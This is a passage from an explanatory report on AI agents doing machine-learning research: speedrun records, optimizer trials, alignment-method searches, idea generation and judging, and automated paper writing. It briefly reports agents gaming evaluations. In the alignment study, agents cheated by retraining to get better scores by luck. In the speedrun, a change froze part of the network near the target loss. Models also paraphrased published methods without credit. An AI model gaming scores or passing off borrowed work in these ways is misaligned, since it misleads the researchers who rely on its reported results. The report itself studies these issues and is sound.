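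Noise can also produce false gains. If repeated timings of the same program vary with a standard deviation of 0.5%, and an agent makes 1,000 edits that don't affect its speed, the best of them will look about 1.6% faster. METR found this in the contest to train a small language model quickly. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 seemed to make progress, but the gains vanished when METR timed their final programs again. The remedy is to measure the winner again, which is easy for a program that runs in milliseconds but takes far more compute for a training run.

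A search can also get stuck near the first good solution. Virk, Edds and colleagues (2026), in *SWARMRESEARCH*, observed that coding agents tend to settle on one approach early and then spend hours on small edits. They attribute this to the agent's long record of work on that approach and to keeping only one current program. Their system starts many agents with empty histories and keeps each one's program separately, while a coordinating agent decides which programs to develop further. On a task to speed up a language model's output, it reached 4.6 times the original speed in about 11 hours, while a single agent reached 1.8 times in 12. It also beat EvoX, a recent evolutionary system, on 13 of 15 tasks, though with only one run per task and often a larger budget.

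The hardest limit is the cost of scoring each attempt. Novikov and colleagues concede that AlphaEvolve cannot handle tasks that need manual experiments, and TTT-Discover works only when scores vary continuously. METR notes that a developer may have to spend millions of dollars on compute before seeing how a new pretraining method affects the largest models. At a million dollars per score, the 25,600 attempts in one TTT-Discover run would cost about $26 billion.

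Developers therefore have to score ideas on small models, where a scale-dependent advance may look worthless. To get around this, they could train each candidate at several small sizes, fit a scaling law, and reward the loss it predicts for a large model. But if the prediction reached 100,000 times beyond the largest test run, an error of only 0.01 in the fitted compute exponent would look like a nearly twofold saving in compute. A search over thousands of candidates would tend to select those whose fits most overstated their performance at large scale.

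## AI agents that change how language models are trained

The cheapest way to test whether AI agents can improve training is to have them train small models. Much of the evidence comes from the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest that produced Muon. People had worked on it for more than a year before AI systems set any records, so it allows a comparison between human and AI improvements. For each improvement, it also matters whether the idea was already in the literature, how much it cost to find, and whether it still helps larger models.

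### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan, a machine learning researcher, started the contest in 2024. Contestants train a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, until its loss on unseen web text falls to 3.28. In the main track, everyone uses eight H100 chips, and the shortest training time wins. Contestants may change the network's design, the optimizer (the rule for updating the parameters), and the code that runs on the chips.

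A faster program can win the main track even if the model learns no more from each passage, so a separate optimizer track counts training steps, each of which is one update of the parameters after a batch of text. Contestants must keep the network and the data fixed, and may change only the optimizer, the starting values of the parameters, and settings such as the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. In the talk *the era of (auto) research*, Elie Bakouch of the AI company Prime Intellect described this track as closer to research because it rewards the best method, however long each step takes (Bakouch, 2026).

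Muon, the contest's most important product, was used to train Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, two large Chinese models. AdamW, the usual optimizer, adjusts the size of the update for each parameter separately, while Muon adjusts the update to a whole matrix of parameters. Such an update is a sum of independent patterns, each with its own strength. A few patterns usually dominate and the model learns the others slowly, so Muon makes all the strengths nearly equal.

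Calculating the patterns exactly would be slow. Muon instead scales the matrix so that no strength exceeds 1, then repeatedly applies a formula to it. In one version, the formula changes each strength x as follows:

x → 2x − 1.5x³ + 0.5x⁵

A strength of 0.1 becomes 0.20, then 0.39, 0.69, 0.97 and 1.00, where it stays. The formula needs only matrix multiplication and addition, which training chips do quickly. The procedure is a form of Newton–Schulz iteration, a decades-old numerical method, so even this breakthrough was partly a new use of known mathematics.

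### Where the speed came from

By March 2026, 36 contributors had set 77 records in the main track and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, classified the records in April with help from Claude Code. It graded each one by depth, from shallow to breakthrough, and by where the idea came from:

| Origin | Example | Combined speedup |
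|---|---|---|
| Imported from a paper or software library | A faster library for attention, the part of a transformer that looks up earlier tokens | 6.7 times |
| Adapted from existing work | Shortcut connections from an image-processing network | 3.0 times |
| Invented in the contest | Muon | 1.6 times |

These factors multiply, so invented ideas supplied about 14% of the speedup on a logarithmic scale. That share understates how much people were inventing by the end. The early records came mostly from updating an old design, and Muon was the only invention among the first 20, whereas a third of the later records were inventions.

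Shallow and moderate ideas together made training about 21 times faster, and deeper ideas account for the remaining factor of about 1.5. One contributor gained 30% largely by switching to a newly released attention library.

Four of the 77 records credit an AI system alongside a person. Two of these systems improved kernels, one improved how the chips share the work, and one, called Station, adjusted the learning rate and started training on shorter passages. METR graded all four improvements as shallow to moderate, and as imports or adaptations. Station also found that one setting had had no effect for months because of a bug people had missed.

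METR warns that four records cannot show that agents have shallower ideas than people, since recent human records picked at random look similar. It is also unclear how many attempts failed, how much compute the systems used, or how closely people directed them. METR's top grade also requires wide adoption, which a record only a few months old could hardly have achieved.

### What a one percent gain costs

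In July, METR compared the cost of human and agent improvements. Two leading contributors estimated how many hours six of their records had taken. They had spent most of their time on ideas that failed, and one said that the bottleneck was ideas, not compute. METR combined these interviews with a language model's estimates for the other records and concluded that people need about 16 hours, at a cost of roughly $2,500, to make training 1% faster. An invented idea took about eight times as much work per 1% speedup as an imported one.

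METR then gave each of six models up to $10,000 and five days to improve record 78. Claude Opus 4.8 made training about 1.5% faster, and GPT-5.5 made it about 1% faster. At the estimated human rate, $10,000 of human work would make it about 4% faster. Opus 4.8 was more cost-effective than humans only for budgets up to about $3,300, and GPT-5.5 only up to about $2,300.

These break-even points depend heavily on the human estimate. If a 1% gain took $10,000 of human work, Opus 4.8 would be the better buy up to $14,400. METR also thinks its setup was inefficient. Each agent had constant access to 32 chips, and experiments made up 70% to 90% of the cost of most runs.

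The speedrun's maintainer reviewed the changes by the two best agents and would have accepted about 70% of them. The maintainer most liked GPT-5.5's overhaul of the code that feeds text to the chips, which the agent worked on after timing the training steps. The maintainer rejected a change that froze part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target, because the change was too closely fitted to that target. Most of the agents' other work was "fiddling with knobs", in the maintainer's words, and less useful for other models.

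### Eighteen models without the internet

Agents have done better on the optimizer track. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a two-week trial in which Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 ran about 10,000 experiments and used 14,000 chip-hours. That compute would cost roughly $30,000 to $40,000 at two to three dollars an hour. Opus 4.7 reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, beating the human baseline of 2,990.

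But the agents depended on new ideas from people. Opus 4.7 built its record on Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that another contestant had just made public. It found Contra-Muon only because Prime Intellect's staff had to restart the agent. In one stage, when the staff required every idea to pass a novelty check, neither agent could improve on the baseline.

In August Prime Intellect tried again without giving the agents internet access, partly because it suspected that they had focused too much on other contestants' entries. *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* covers 153 runs by 18 models, with eight H200 chips per run. The agents started from a well-tuned program that needed 3,290 steps, compared with 2,600 for the best human entry. To claim a record, an agent had to train the model eight times from fixed random starts and get an average loss below 3.27859. An agent would meet this threshold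 by luck alone in about one in a thousand claims.

| Model | Steps after 24 hours | Best result | Share of the gap to the human record closed | Days of agent time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3,010 | 2,726 | 82% | 8.7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3,045 | 2,920 | 54% | 2.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 3,125 | 2,930 | 52% | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3,180 | 3,018 | 39% | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3,160 | 3,042 | 36% | 6.1 |
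| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 3,205 | 3,205 | 12% | 1.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3,234 | 3,234 | 8% | 1.1 |

Fable 5's result is impressive for an agent that could not look anything up. If it used all eight chips throughout, the run took about 1,700 chip-hours, which would cost $3,000 to $5,000 to rent.

The ranking is imprecise. Two runs of the same model were typically about 54 steps apart after a day, more than the difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5 at that point. Prime Intellect then continued only the most promising runs, for very different lengths of time. Still, Fable 5 and Opus 5 led whether the company gave every model the same number of hours, experiments or output tokens, though stronger models have come out since.

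Nearly all the models had the same winning ideas, such as keeping the learning rate high for longer or averaging the parameters near the end of training. The strong models stood out by handling noise better. The eight-run rule implies that the final loss has a standard deviation of about 0.0013 across random starts. A change that truly lowers the loss by 0.001 would then look harmful in 29% of comparisons between single runs. This falls to 17% with three runs of each version and to 6% with eight.

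Weaker models dropped whole families of ideas after one disappointing run or a crash caused by their own code. Grok 4.5 lost a useful technique twice because of its own bugs. Stronger models repeated borderline tests and paid for eight runs only when the odds justified it. Prime Intellect had given the agents a slightly exaggerated figure for the noise, and in 62 of about 100 agent runs, the agent checked it by measuring the noise itself. In 42 agent runs, the agent also found that repeating the same recipe from the same random start gives a slightly different loss each time. This variation is much smaller than the variation between starts, so comparing two recipes from the same start gives a clearer answer for the same money.

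The best agents also revisited old results when the recipe changed. Kimi K3 removed two parts of its previous record-setting recipe after a new technique made them useless. Fable 5 ran out of single changes that helped, so it began testing pairs and found some that helped when combined, even though each change was harmful on its own.

Some agents tested ideas on toy problems before using them in a training run. Kimi K3 searched for better coefficients for Muon's formula. A standard version left the strengths between 0.68 and 1.13, and the new coefficients brought them to within 0.1% of 1. In real training, however, the loss was 0.002 higher. If each figure came from a single run, chance could explain the difference. But the result does not support the theory that Muon works better the more exactly it equalizes the strengths.

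None of the 153 runs produced a fundamentally new method. Prime Intellect cannot tell whether this is a limit of the models or a result of the contest, where agents can already do well by combining known techniques. People rarely invent something like Muon either, so a few months of agent runs without a breakthrough are weak evidence that the models can't do it. The agents compare worse on smaller inventions, because people published several new variants of Muon during the weeks of the spring trial, while the agents that had to be original made no progress.

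### Searching for better recipes

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, popularized this kind of search in March 2026 with a simple program called autoresearch. An agent edits the training code of Karpathy's model nanochat, runs a short experiment, keeps the change if it helps, and repeats. According to Fortune (2026), the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Latent Space's *Autoresearch* (2026) lists changes to attention, the optimizer's settings and the starting values of the parameters, and does not count them as novel research.

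This type of search may not need a language model. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison in which agents' edits to the autoresearch code behaved like ordinary tuning of settings, and two standard tuning methods that use no language model did better than the agents.

Recursive's *First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) reports a larger gain on the same task, which allows five minutes of training on one chip. Recursive's system pursues many lines of research at once, combines the promising ones and checks the results for luck and cheating. A community of several dozen people and hundreds of their agents had also developed a training recipe for the task. The system's recipe needed about three quarters as much training time as the community's to match the result of Karpathy's original overnight run. The system also lowered the speedrun record from 79.7 to 77.5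 seconds.

The gain came from many changes combined, and one of the most valuable was a richer memory for the most recent tokens. In another test, the system started from a plain transformer instead of Karpathy's optimized program and still beat the community's best recipe. Recursive concedes that this does not prove the system rediscovered the techniques independently, because its underlying models may already know many of the public ones.

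Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents can do more than adjust settings. Two agents ran 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos, a task that does not involve training a language model. Network design explained 94% of the differences in score, and the settings within a design explained the other 6%. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985 out of 1, compared with 0.965 for designs and settings picked at random.

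This is weaker evidence of invention than it sounds, since the agents chose from existing parts. The choice of model also mattered far more than the other choices. All of the top 100 experiments used V-JEPA 2, Meta's model trained on video, while 92% of the bottom 100 used a model trained only on still images. Over the whole project, most of the improvement came from fixing bugs. The experiments took 3,227 chip-hours, or about $6,500 at $2 an hour.

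### Rewriting the training algorithm

Settings are numbers that a training algorithm takes as given. Changing the algorithm itself, such as by giving it a new objective or update rule, could be more valuable than changing its settings because every later training run could use the new algorithm. Chi and colleagues built AI4AI-Bench to measure how often agents make such changes. It contains ten research programs, each with a different kind of algorithm, including reinforcement learning and methods for making a model forget information. An agent gets four hours on one chip to improve the code. The new code then runs from scratch for up to 12 hours, and a hidden test scores the resulting model.

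Six AI systems averaged 0.166 across 290 attempts, on a scale where 0.1 matches the existing algorithm and 1 is perfect. The best system, based on Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the agent did worse than the algorithm it started with. The scores are low partly because a perfect score can be impossible. In one task, it would require predicting every token of ordinary text with certainty.

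The agents changed something in 263 attempts. In 122 of these they changed the learning procedure, meaning the objective, the update rule, the training signal or the data. In the other 141 they adjusted only things such as settings or the length of training. Attempts that changed the learning procedure scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the others. When the models reasoned at greater length, the share of attempts that changed the learning procedure rose from 8% to 64%. Longer reasoning may also have improved the code in other ways, so it isn't clear how much of the higher score came from changing the learning procedure.

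Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, gave an agent system called POISE the narrower task of improving GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same problem. For each new version, POISE stored the code, the results and a written diagnosis of what went right or wrong, and used these to plan the next one. It tried 63 variants on a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters. The best variant changed how GRPO scales and compares rare successes, and raised the weighted average score on six benchmarks from 47.8 to 52.5.

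About 70% of that gain comes from solving five more problems on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The share solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 26.7% to 43.3%. POISE also used the same average to decide which variants to develop, so the best of the 63 probably scored well partly by luck. Larger tests on new problems would be needed to tell whether the variant is better than GRPO.

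Agents can also improve how a trained model uses its computing time. A common method is to have a model answer a question 64 times and take the most frequent answer. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Improving LLMs*, asked Claude Code to write a program that decides when to start another answer, continue one, abandon it or stop. They recorded 128 answers to each question in advance, so the agent could test a program by replaying them instead of generating new ones. The search for a program took 160 minutes and cost $39.90.

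The resulting program used about 70% fewer tokens than the 64-answer method, with the same average accuracy. Hand-written rules had already achieved part of this saving. For the smallest model, a simple rule that stops once the answers agree had cut tokens by about a third. The new program also worked on two competitions that were not used in the search. It reduces the computation needed to use a model, not to train one, but replaying recorded results could help wherever experiments are expensive and researchers can record the possible outcomes beforehand.

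### Automated alignment researchers

Alignment research tries to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026), by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, who were working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, tested whether agents could do some of this research. The researchers chose ten failures that benchmarks can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false beliefs). For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods, and shared their results. Each method was used to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one chip.

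The agents reduced all ten failures, including on benchmarks they had not seen. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers contributed 30 ideas for seven of the failures. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the human ideas. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150 an hour.

The comparison favours the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts. On three of the seven failures, every human idea either scored zero or did too much damage to the model's general abilities, and people might have fixed some of these problems with a second try. The study does show that agents able to run many experiments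 beat experts who could not run any.

The check on general abilities was also fairly loose, since it would have caught only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. All ten of the agents' best methods made the models worse at following detailed instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

Most of the methods were close to existing ones. For sycophancy, 98% followed the same published approach. Chen and colleagues then tried accepting only methods that a language model judged novel. For sycophancy and power seeking, the winning methods got higher novelty scores than the human ideas and reduced the failures at least as well on the main benchmarks. In a separate test with simulated conversations, the more novel method did much better on power seeking but worse on sycophancy. Novelty may have been easier to find here than in the speedrun because fewer people had spent years improving the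 starting point.

A reviewing model found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods. In 26 of these cases, the agent had trained the same model again to get a better score by chance. Chen and colleagues reported none of the 39 methods as winners.

Anthropic had earlier given nine agents the harder problem of training a strong model on labels from a weaker one. A score of 1 means the strong model does as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, for about $18,000. This problem also has an automatic score, so the result may not carry over to alignment questions where people disagree about what counts as success.

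### Moving to larger models

Muon is the best example of an idea from the speedrun that still worked at a much larger scale, going from 124 million parameters to about a trillion in Kimi K2. No agent's method from these experiments has been shown to work across a similar increase. Prime Intellect is not strongly convinced that methods from its runs would scale. Fable 5's recipe needs 17% fewer steps than the baseline, but the optimizer track doesn't count how long each step takes, so the saving in compute could be smaller than 17%.

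Karpathy's agent found the 20 changes on a 12-layer network. Together, they cut the time a 24-layer network needed to match GPT-2 by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. It is encouraging that the changes also helped a larger network. Under the corrected Chinchilla formula, however, a saving of this size would remove only about 2% of the reducible loss. A test at one larger size also cannot show whether the benefit grows with compute, as the benefit of a scale-dependent advance would.

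The token-saving program of Zheng and colleagues worked on models of four sizes, from 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The agent had used all four sizes during its search, so the program was tested on new questions but not on larger models.

Chen and colleagues tested transfer more directly by applying the agents' best methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large as the original ones, and the improvements held. They also let agents work on models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters for a week, with similar success.

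Their most ambitious test used a weaker commercial model to train a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to reduce all ten failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial training for good behaviour but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The model trained with the best solution, which used only about 2,400 examples, scored 65% on a behavioural test, compared with 72% for the released version of Opus 4.8. The 65% is somewhat inflated because Sonnet 5 had optimized for that test. Sonnet 5 could create only training data, not new training methods, so the result provides little evidence about whether an agent could invent an algorithm for a model of that size.

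## Generating and choosing research ideas

The agents that improved small training runs could try an idea and learn within hours whether it helped. It takes far longer to test an explanation of why loss follows a power law, or a method that helps only at large scale. Researchers can run few such tests, so models must propose good ideas and somebody must recognize them before testing them.

### Rating ideas on paper

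When no verifier exists, experts can rate an idea without knowing who wrote it, search the literature for earlier versions, or carry the idea out. Rating takes the least work, but experts are most easily fooled when rating, because they know only part of the literature and have to guess whether the idea would work.

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, ran the first head-to-head comparison of this kind. They paid 49 language-technology researchers to write one idea each for a better way of prompting a language model. An agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote ideas on the same topics. Another model put all the ideas into one style, and 79 experts reviewed them blind, with these average scores out of 10:

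| | Human ideas | AI ideas, picked by a model | AI ideas, picked by a researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.84 | 5.64 | 5.81 |
| Excitement | 4.55 | 5.19 | 5.46 |
| Feasibility | 6.61 | 6.34 | 6.44 |
| Expected effectiveness | 5.13 | 5.47 | 5.55 |
| Overall | 4.68 | 4.85 | 5.34 |

The AI ideas' lead in novelty held up in all three of the team's statistical tests. But the human ideas were fairly weak competition, since most of the writers thought of theirs on the spot, and the writers on average ranked their idea only in the top 43% of their own past ideas. The reviewers' overall scores also correlated closely with novelty and excitement but almost not at all with feasibility, so an impractical idea could score well.

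### Carrying the ideas out

The team then tested whether the lead would hold once researchers carried out the ideas (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025, *The Ideation–Execution Gap*). They randomly assigned 19 of the human ideas and 24 of the AI ideas to 43 researchers, who did not know where the ideas came from. Each researcher spent about 103 hours on the project and wrote a short paper. The researchers could change details such as the dataset, but not the proposed method. A new group of 58 experts reviewed the results blind.

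| | Human ideas, before and after | AI ideas, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | 5.8 → 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 5.7 → 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 6.0 → 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 5.4 → 3.4 |

The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more on all four measures. The human ideas ended up ahead on each, but with only 43 projects, that lead could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that the AI ideas only looked better on paper, and weaker evidence that the human ideas were better.

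Reviewers of the written ideas had often assumed that the method would work, while reviewers of the finished projects could see when it barely beat a simple alternative, cost too much to run, or had not been compared with an obvious alternative. Six AI ideas had also called for human evaluation, for example by native speakers of several languages, which the researchers replaced with automatic scoring to save time and money. Leaving out those six ideas did not change the result. Selection may also have contributed, because a model had picked the agent's ideas from a large pool by how good they looked on paper.

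The scores before and after the experiments were only weakly correlated in most cases, and for AI ideas the excitement scores were moderately negatively correlated. If experts cannot predict which prompting techniques will work, they will probably find it at least as hard to tell which theory of learning is right.

Neither study shows what current models can do, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a 2024 model and prompting tricks are a narrow kind of research. Anthropic's automated alignment researchers beat experienced researchers' ideas in experiments, but only the AI agents could learn from their results. That comparison does not test whether a current model's first proposal would hold up better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet's did.

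### Borrowed ideas

A reviewer who doesn't know the source of an idea will call it new. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, therefore asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled any of 50 research documents written by language models. The experts judged that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing method step by step or borrowed heavily from earlier work, and none of the 12 acknowledged the source. In separate tests, automated plagiarism detectors were poor at catching ideas that a model had deliberately copied.

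People also reinvent old methods, so the figure is a better reason to search more thoroughly for earlier work than to rank models below people. A search can show that an idea is old, but even a thorough one can't prove that it is new, because the source may be in another field under another name.

Borrowing ideas is not necessarily a defect when the goal is to make training cheaper, and borrowed ideas produced most of the speedup in the NanoGPT speedrun. Borrowing matters more when the question is whether a model can produce a new theory, because a fluent paraphrase of a little-known paper can be mistaken for one.

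### Many samples, few ideas

A model can write thousands of proposals overnight, but most may be near-duplicates, which limits how far volume can make up for a low success rate. In 2024, Si and colleagues generated 4,000 ideas on each topic, used a small model to measure how similar they were, and discarded near-duplicates. Only about 200 ideas per topic, or 5%, remained. The exact share depends on a similarity threshold that the team chose by inspection, but the number of distinct ideas also levelled off as the agent generated more, so further sampling would have added little.

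This happens because every sample comes from the same parameters and nearly the same prompt. Suppose a model proposes its most common idea one time in 20 and an unusual but correct idea one time in 10,000. In 4,000 samples, the common idea will appear about 200 times, while the unusual one has only a 33% chance of appearing. Reinforcement learning can make this worse by concentrating a model's answers on approaches that have already worked.

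Asking for variety is not enough. The agent's prompts listed the titles of all its earlier ideas, told it not to repeat them, and included randomly selected papers for inspiration. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found, with more recent models, that assigning different topics works better. Six models wrote more than 90,000 proposals in four areas of computer science, using only literature published through 2025. One score measures how much of a proposal's content is absent from similar proposals. For machine learning systems, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite scored 17% when its agents were given only the field, and 53% when each agent had a topic and could look up the others' earlier proposals. Papers that researchers published in 2026 scored 85%.

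Claude Haiku 4.5 reached 81% with the same method, close to the human level. Despite this variety, its proposals rarely matched the ideas that researchers pursued. The team split each idea into five parts, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and measured how many parts of the 2026 papers the proposals matched, giving more weight to parts that rarely match. Haiku's proposals matched 2.3%, while the human papers matched 13.6% of one another. Across all models and areas, the proposals reached about 18% of the human level. Making the set of proposals up to 17 times larger helped little.

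A low score could be a sign of originality, since a revolutionary idea would match nothing that other researchers published. To check this, Zhong and colleagues had experts review proposals and papers blind, and the AI proposals that matched no human paper got the worst reviews. So probably few of these were overlooked opportunities, though reviewers are least reliable on this kind of idea. The comparison is also somewhat unfair to the models, because someone writing in August 2026 had read papers from earlier that year, and several of the models are small, cheap versions. However, the models trained before 2026 matched more human ideas than the later ones, so newer training data did not help.

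The proposals agreed with the human papers far more often on the problem than on the approach. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) found nearly the opposite in political economy, where the newest models designed better studies than a leading political scientist had published but mostly failed to pick better questions. Both findings can be true, because naming a problem that many people are working on is much easier than finding a better question than an expert did.

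### Judging proposals

If models generate more ideas than people can read, models will have to do some of the choosing. They did this poorly in 2024, when Si and colleagues tested whether five automatic judges could tell ideas that experts had ranked near the top from those ranked near the bottom. The best judge was right 53.3% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The same judge had picked the accepted paper in 71.4% of pairs of conference submissions, each rewritten as a proposal. Its success on ideas from real papers, some of which it may have seen in training, evidently did not carry over to untested ideas. Model judges may also undervalue novelty. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that models reviewing papers give too much weight to technical validity and too little to novelty.

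The most careful recent test is *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. In each of the 92 pairs of proposals in the final test, a strongly confident researcher had scored the two at least two points apart. Scores from researchers who had not discussed the proposals with that person favoured the same proposal an estimated 77% of the time.

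Claude Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 60% of the pairs, and the other 18 models scored within the range expected from guessing. Even the 60% could be chance. With 92 pairs, a guesser's score has a standard deviation of about 5 points, so the best of 19 independent guessers would score about 60% on average. There is some reason to think that Fable 5 did better than guessing, because its score rose from 48% to 60% when it reasoned for longer. It improved in the same way when it scored one proposal at a time.

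A specific bias seems to cause part of the trouble. Most pairs combine proposals written for different questions, and Fable 5 scored 69% on those 74, which implies it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. In those 18 pairs, both proposals answer the same question, and the models tended to favour the more direct answer, although they were instructed not to focus on directness. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, the models improved by 17 points on these pairs. A better prompt or some training might fix much of this bias.

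Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were among the strongest models on general tests of agents, yet Baig and colleagues found that both scored near chance at judging proposals on TASTE. Either general ability does not carry over to judging proposals, or TASTE is too small and noisy to show that it does.

### When experts disagree

The human labels limit what any test of this kind can measure. Before the discussions and the filtering, researchers agreed with one another on only 53% of pairs. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher independently has a chance q of picking it. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

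agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

At 53% agreement, q is about 0.62, so a perfect judge would match a researcher's label only about 62% of the time and would be hard to distinguish from a guesser in a small test. At 77% agreement, q is about 0.87, so a perfect judge would score about 87%. In that case, Fable 5's score of 60% would mean that it picks the better proposal about 64% of the time.

Filtering makes the test usable but also easier, because it keeps the pairs in which somebody saw a large difference. A laboratory choosing among its ten best proposals has a harder task, and its experts would probably agree less than 77% of the time.

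Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes, but it helps less with the 23% that came from different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would carry over to new cases, or the 21% that came from weighing importance, novelty and practicality differently. The researchers also had only about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

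A more serious problem is that experts can agree and still be wrong. A model trained to match the labels in TASTE would learn what safety researchers like, but the 2025 follow-up by Si and colleagues suggests that researchers' opinions of an idea on paper poorly predict whether it works.

### Why choosing matters for theory

A bad choice wastes little compute when a test takes five minutes on one chip, but it wastes much more in the search for a theory of scaling, where a convincing test may require training models across a wide range of sizes. Suppose agents write 1,000 proposals for raising the scaling exponent, of which 10 would work, and a developer can test only 10 at large scale. The table shows what the developer can expect from judges of different quality, assuming that each judge's scores contain random error that follows a bell curve and that the developer tests the 10 highest-scoring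 proposals.

| How often the judge prefers a working idea to a failing one | Expected successes in 10 tests | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (guessing) | 0.1 | 10% |
| 60% | 0.24 | 22% |
| 77% | 0.94 | 63% |
| 90% | 2.7 | 95% |
| 100% | 10 | 100% |

With the 60% judge, nearly all the good ideas go unused. Generating ten times as many proposals of the same quality would raise the expected number of successes only from 0.24 to about 0.31. Keeping the original 1,000 proposals and improving the judge to 77% would raise it to 0.94. The 60% and 77% figures come from TASTE, where they measure agreement with experts, so real judges could be better or worse at finding ideas that work.

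The developer can also test ideas with small experiments, which can be a better guide than opinion, and current models are strong at this kind of work. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight research problems, such as choosing data for pretraining, with 40 hours on one H100 chip for each attempt. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code so that coding ability would not decide the outcome. Twenty-four human experts worked under the same conditions.

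Claude Opus 5.5 matched the scores of the best expert attempts with 2.3 times less computing, at about a thirtieth of the cost. The 95% confidence interval for the computing ratio is 1.15 to 4.37, so the lead is probably real, but its size is uncertain. Models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, while their final scores relative to the experts have doubled only every 14.6 months.

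TasteVal and TASTE support different conclusions because they test different situations. In TasteVal, the problem is fixed and feedback comes quickly, so a model can recover from a bad choice, much as the strongest agents in the optimizer speedrun did by repeating borderline tests. TASTE requires the model to judge a whole project without any results. Choosing a theory of learning is at first like TASTE, and becomes more like TasteVal only if someone can find a quick experiment that provides evidence about the theory.

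Quick experiments on small models can miss an advance whose benefit depends on scale. A theory that explains scaling can be easier to screen because it also makes predictions about small models. For example, if the frequency of skills in the training text sets the data exponent (how quickly loss falls as data increases), then changing those frequencies should change the exponent even in models small enough to train in an afternoon. When a proposal includes such a prediction, the developer has a reason to test it that does not depend on anyone's research taste.

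## AI research judged by reviewers and laboratory experiments

Even a well-chosen idea can lead to a bad study. After an agent runs its experiments and writes a paper, a person often has to decide whether the conclusions hold, because no program can. Papers about AI go to peer reviewers, who mostly judge the text. In biology and chemistry, a laboratory experiment can also show that an idea is wrong.

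### How The AI Scientist writes a paper

The AI Scientist, from the Japanese company Sakana AI and several universities, is the best-known system for producing whole papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system's four stages. The AI Scientist works only on machine learning, where experiments run on a computer.

First, a language model fills an archive with research directions in a field the user names. For each, it writes a title, a reason to pursue it and an experiment plan. It then searches a database of papers and drops ideas that closely resemble published work.

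The system then runs experiments in one of two modes. In the simpler mode, a person supplies working code, such as a program that trains a small transformer on Shakespeare, and the system modifies it in up to five planned experiments. In the more open mode, the system writes its own code and searches a tree of experiments. It marks an experiment as buggy if the script crashes or if a model that reads images finds a misleading chart. It then repairs some buggy experiments and refines some that work. The system starts with a basic prototype, then tunes the settings, runs the main experiments, and finally removes parts of the method to see what each contributes.

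In the third stage, the system writes the paper from its notes and charts and looks for literature to cite. Finally, a language model called the Automated Reviewer writes five reviews and combines them into a decision to accept or reject.

Lu and colleagues tested this reviewer on real submissions to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. On papers from 2025, which the model could not have seen in training, it averaged 66% accuracy across accepted and rejected papers. Human reviewers got the same figure in an experiment at another conference, but they made the opposite mistakes:

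| | Human reviewers | Automated Reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Good papers rejected | 52% | 17% |
| Bad papers accepted | 17% | 52% |

Here "good" means that the conference accepted the paper. The difference matters when an agent writes many papers. If it writes 1,000 and 50 are good, the Automated Reviewer would accept about 42 good papers and 494 bad ones at these rates, so only one in 13 of the papers it accepted would be good. Human reviewers would miss half of the good papers, but about one in eight of those they accepted would be good.

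### The workshop test

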